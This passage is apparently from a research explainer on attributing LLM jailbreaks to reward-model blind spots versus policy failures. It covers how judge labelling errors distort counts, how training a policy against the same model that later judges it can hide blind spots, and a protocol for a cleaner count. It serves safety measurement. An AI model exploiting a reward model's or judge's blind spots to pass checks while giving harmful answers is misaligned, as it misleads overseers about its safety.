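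The reward model's miss rate also changes with the attack. In Wu and colleagues' tests, some reward models gave the harmful answer the higher score more than half the time when a jailbreak template surrounded the request. If an unfamiliar attack raised m to 50% and b to 40%, the blind-spot share would be 67%, almost the same as for the familiar attacks in the table. Unfamiliar attacks could therefore make either explanation more common, depending on whether they cause more errors in the reward model or the policy.

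A single figure for a mixed set of prompts depends mostly on how many prompts of each kind the set contains. For the same policy and reward model, the blind-spot share is 42% with 900 prompts like those in the first column and 100 like those in the second, and 17% with 500 of each.

The formula also counts blind spots that accompany a jailbreak without necessarily causing it. In the second column, the policy fails on 40% of prompts even when the reward model is right. If the 50 prompts with a blind spot are about as difficult as the rest, the policy would have failed on about 20 of them anyway. Blind spots would then have caused about 20 of the 420 jailbreaks, or 5%. The same correction barely changes the first column, where blind spots would still have caused 39 of the 59 jailbreaks, or 66%.

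### How labelling errors distort the count

Sorting jailbreaks by cause first requires deciding which answers are harmful. Errors in this step greatly affect the result, because a harmless answer that a judge labels as a jailbreak looks just like a reward model blind spot.

Suppose a judge flags 100 answers as jailbreaks, but 30 of them are harmless. The reward model rightly scores those 30 at or above a refusal, and wrongly does the same for 7 of the 70 harmful answers. An investigator who trusts the judge will count 37 blind spots among 100 jailbreaks, or 37%, but the real share is 7 out of 70, or 10%.

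If f is the share of flagged answers that are harmless, h is the share of those that score at or above a refusal, and s is the real blind-spot share, then

apparent share = f·h + (1 − f)·s

The investigator can estimate f and h by having people check a random sample of the flagged answers, and then solve for s. In the example, s is (0.37 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.10.

The invented figure of 30% is quite realistic. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models under one attack. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found 48 real successes. The table shows results for four of the evaluators. The last column applies the formula to their counts, assuming that the reward model approves every harmless answer and misjudges 10% of the harmful ones.

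| Evaluator | Answers flagged | Harmless answers among them | Real successes missed | Apparent blind-spot share if the real one is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 68 | 27 (40%) | 7 | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 3 | 38% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 (18%) | 21 | 26% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 45 (78%) | 35 | 80% |

With these evaluators, the same reward model could appear to have a blind spot in anywhere from a quarter to 80% of jailbreaks. The 80% figure is probably too high, because many of the harmless answers that OpenAI Moderation flagged were refusals that mentioned weapons, and a reward model might prefer either of two refusals. If only half of the 45 harmless answers scored at or above the comparison refusal, the apparent share would be 41%, which is still four times the real share.

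Llama Guard 3 flagged only about 2% of the harmless answers, but these errors made up nearly a third of its apparent jailbreaks because real successes were rare. That share should be smaller for attacks that usually work. Wan and colleagues describe their own labels as a reference point rather than the truth, because one person assigned them using one definition of harm.

Some attacks produce many more mislabelled answers than others. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, the attack's success rate across three models was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. They read the 50 Vicuna answers that a scoring model had selected, and 31 only translated the request back into English. The reward model might be giving a reasonable score to a harmless translation, which an investigator who relied on keywords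 could mistake for a large blind spot.

Using the same judge throughout does not solve this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two equally vulnerable systems have average measured attack success rates of 60% and 46% because the judge classifies their answers with different accuracy. The paper also suggests that attacks which add meaningless strings may cause the target model to produce nonsense that judges misclassify as successes. Such an attack could seem to involve more blind spots than another only because it produces more nonsense.

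Labelling errors can also hide blind spots. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes with Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation such as fake news. If a reward model has trouble with the same subtle answers, the classifier will leave many of the jailbreaks that involve blind spots out of the count. Suppose 20 of 100 real jailbreaks involve a blind spot. A classifier that catches half of those 20 and 90% of the other 80 will find 10 and 72, so the measured share will be about 12% instead of 20%.

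The quality of the harmful answer can also affect which explanation seems to hold. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke them and measured their accuracy. The jailbroken answers were up to 92% less accurate. If harmful answers lose accuracy in the same way, a reward model that values accuracy might score one below a refusal because it is wrong or muddled, without recognising that it is harmful. The margin would be positive and the investigator would blame the policy, but the reward model might still approve a competent harmful answer to the same request.

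Better judging helps. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods and found that they differed substantially in how well they matched human labels, even though most used the same judge model. More structured methods generally did better. *MT-JailBench* (2026) evaluated multi-message attacks and counted a success only when three judges agreed. Success rates fell most for attacks that researchers had originally scored with permissive yes-or-no judges. Requiring agreement should reduce false successes, but it also excludes subtle harmful answers that even one judge misses.

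### When the reward model is also the judge

The most serious labelling problem arises when the same model supplies the training reward and labels the jailbreaks. If that model classifies a harmful answer as safe, the answer never enters the count. The count includes only jailbreaks that the reward model classified as harmful, so almost all of them will seem to be policy generalization failures.

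Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) is an example. The lab built a safety verifier by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on labelled answers, and used it to provide rewards for safety data during reinforcement learning. It then used this verifier to judge the finished model's answers to jailbreaks, which it sorted into Wei and colleagues' two categories. The table shows the share of answers that the verifier judged harmless:

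| Model | Competing objectives, one message | Mismatched generalization, one message | Competing objectives, several messages | Mismatched generalization, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before training | 76.2% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 39.1% |
| SafeWork-R1 | 97.6% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.4% | 64.6% |

These results can't show whether SafeWork-R1's training had blind spots. The comparison with Claude also favours SafeWork-R1, because the lab trained the model to satisfy this judge. On the lab's own test set, the verifier misclassified about 14% of answers.

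When Shanghai AI Lab researchers read some of the conversations, they found that SafeWork-R1's answers occasionally contained harmful content without getting correspondingly high harm scores from the verifier. They suggest that the verifier may miss harm that is subtle or depends on context. They don't report how many such answers they found, which would have given a first estimate of the blind-spot share.

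Some of the improvement was probably real, because the share of completely harmless answers rose from 39.1% to 65.3% on FLAMES, a set of adversarial Chinese questions about human values that the lab graded with a separate scorer. But FLAMES uses different prompts from the jailbreak tests, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the verifier's miss rate.

Training against the judge can also increase the share of jailbreaks caused by its blind spots while making those blind spots harder to detect. Suppose that before training, a policy gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and the reward model recognises 90 of those answers as harmful. Training removes nine tenths of the recognised failures and none of the others, leaving 9 recognised and 10 missed. The real attack success rate is then 1.9%, and blind spots account for 10 of the 19 remaining jailbreaks. If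 the reward model is the judge, the measured rate is 0.9% and none of the jailbreaks appear to come from blind spots.

A judge can have this effect without being identical to the reward model. One of the evaluators that Nguyen and colleagues tested was trained on pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, much as a reward model is. It counted no successes for an attack that nests the request in fiction, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. These answers have no human labels, so it isn't clear which evaluator was wrong. If the Qwen3 judge was right, a reward model trained on similar comparisons might share the other evaluator's blind spot, and checking one against the other wouldn't reveal it.

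Ganguli and colleagues' preference-model rankings had a related weakness, because preference models also selected some of the answers. ARES keeps the judge separate from the reward model, but the judge could still miss harm. Because the judge both helped choose the training prompts and graded the final tests, neither step would reveal its mistakes.

### What a usable count would require

A developer with its own reward model and training records could produce a count that avoids most of these problems:

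1. Choose the requests and disguises at random before looking at any reward scores. Sort the disguises by whether policy training included similar ones, and report a separate share for each group.
2. Put each request to the policy in plain form too, and drop the ones it answers harmfully, since those are not jailbreaks. This could matter a great deal. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, up to 59% of the unsafe answers under attack could have come from requests that the models also answered unsafely when asked plainly (11.08 / 18.65).
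3. Keep one randomly chosen answer to each disguised request. Picking the most harmful-looking answer from a large sample gives the judge more chances to make a false accusation, as Nguyen and colleagues warn.
4. Have people label the answers according to a written definition of harm, without seeing the reward scores. At least two people should label each answer.
5. Score each harmful answer and several of the policy's own refusals with the total reward from training, giving the reward model the same input it had then. If the policy never refuses the disguised prompt, use its refusal of the plain request and record the case separately.
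6. Divide the cases with positive margins into missing coverage, lost signals, the pull of the reference model and strict generalization failures, using the training records.

Human labelling is probably the most expensive step, but it need not cover every answer. Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators all rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and all accepted 10. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes. People could label all the disputed answers and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for the sampling. The random sample is essential because a reward model is most likely to miss the same kind of harm that every automated evaluator misses.

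The definition of harm needs testing before the main count. In Maple and colleagues' study, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers. They agreed closely on whether an answer was unsafe (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and on how far it helped someone carry it out (0.63). Reviewers could therefore agree that an answer was unsafe but disagree about why. A reward model might penalise practical help but overlook an approving tone, so the count should record both judgements.

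About 385 confirmed jailbreaks in each group would be enough to estimate a blind-spot share near 10% to within 3 percentage points, or one near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. Collecting that many would take about 8,300 answers if 4.6% of attacks succeed, as in Wan and colleagues' test, or about 920 if 42% succeed. The study would need more if many of the answers came from the same few requests or disguises, because those cases tend to fail together.

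This would still only count blind spots that accompanied jailbreaks. To estimate how many jailbreaks the blind spots caused, the developer could run the paired comparison suggested for ARES, using the human labels to correct the scores for one of the two copies of the policy. In the earlier example with b at 40%, about half of the 40 blind-spot jailbreaks would probably remain even with corrected scores.
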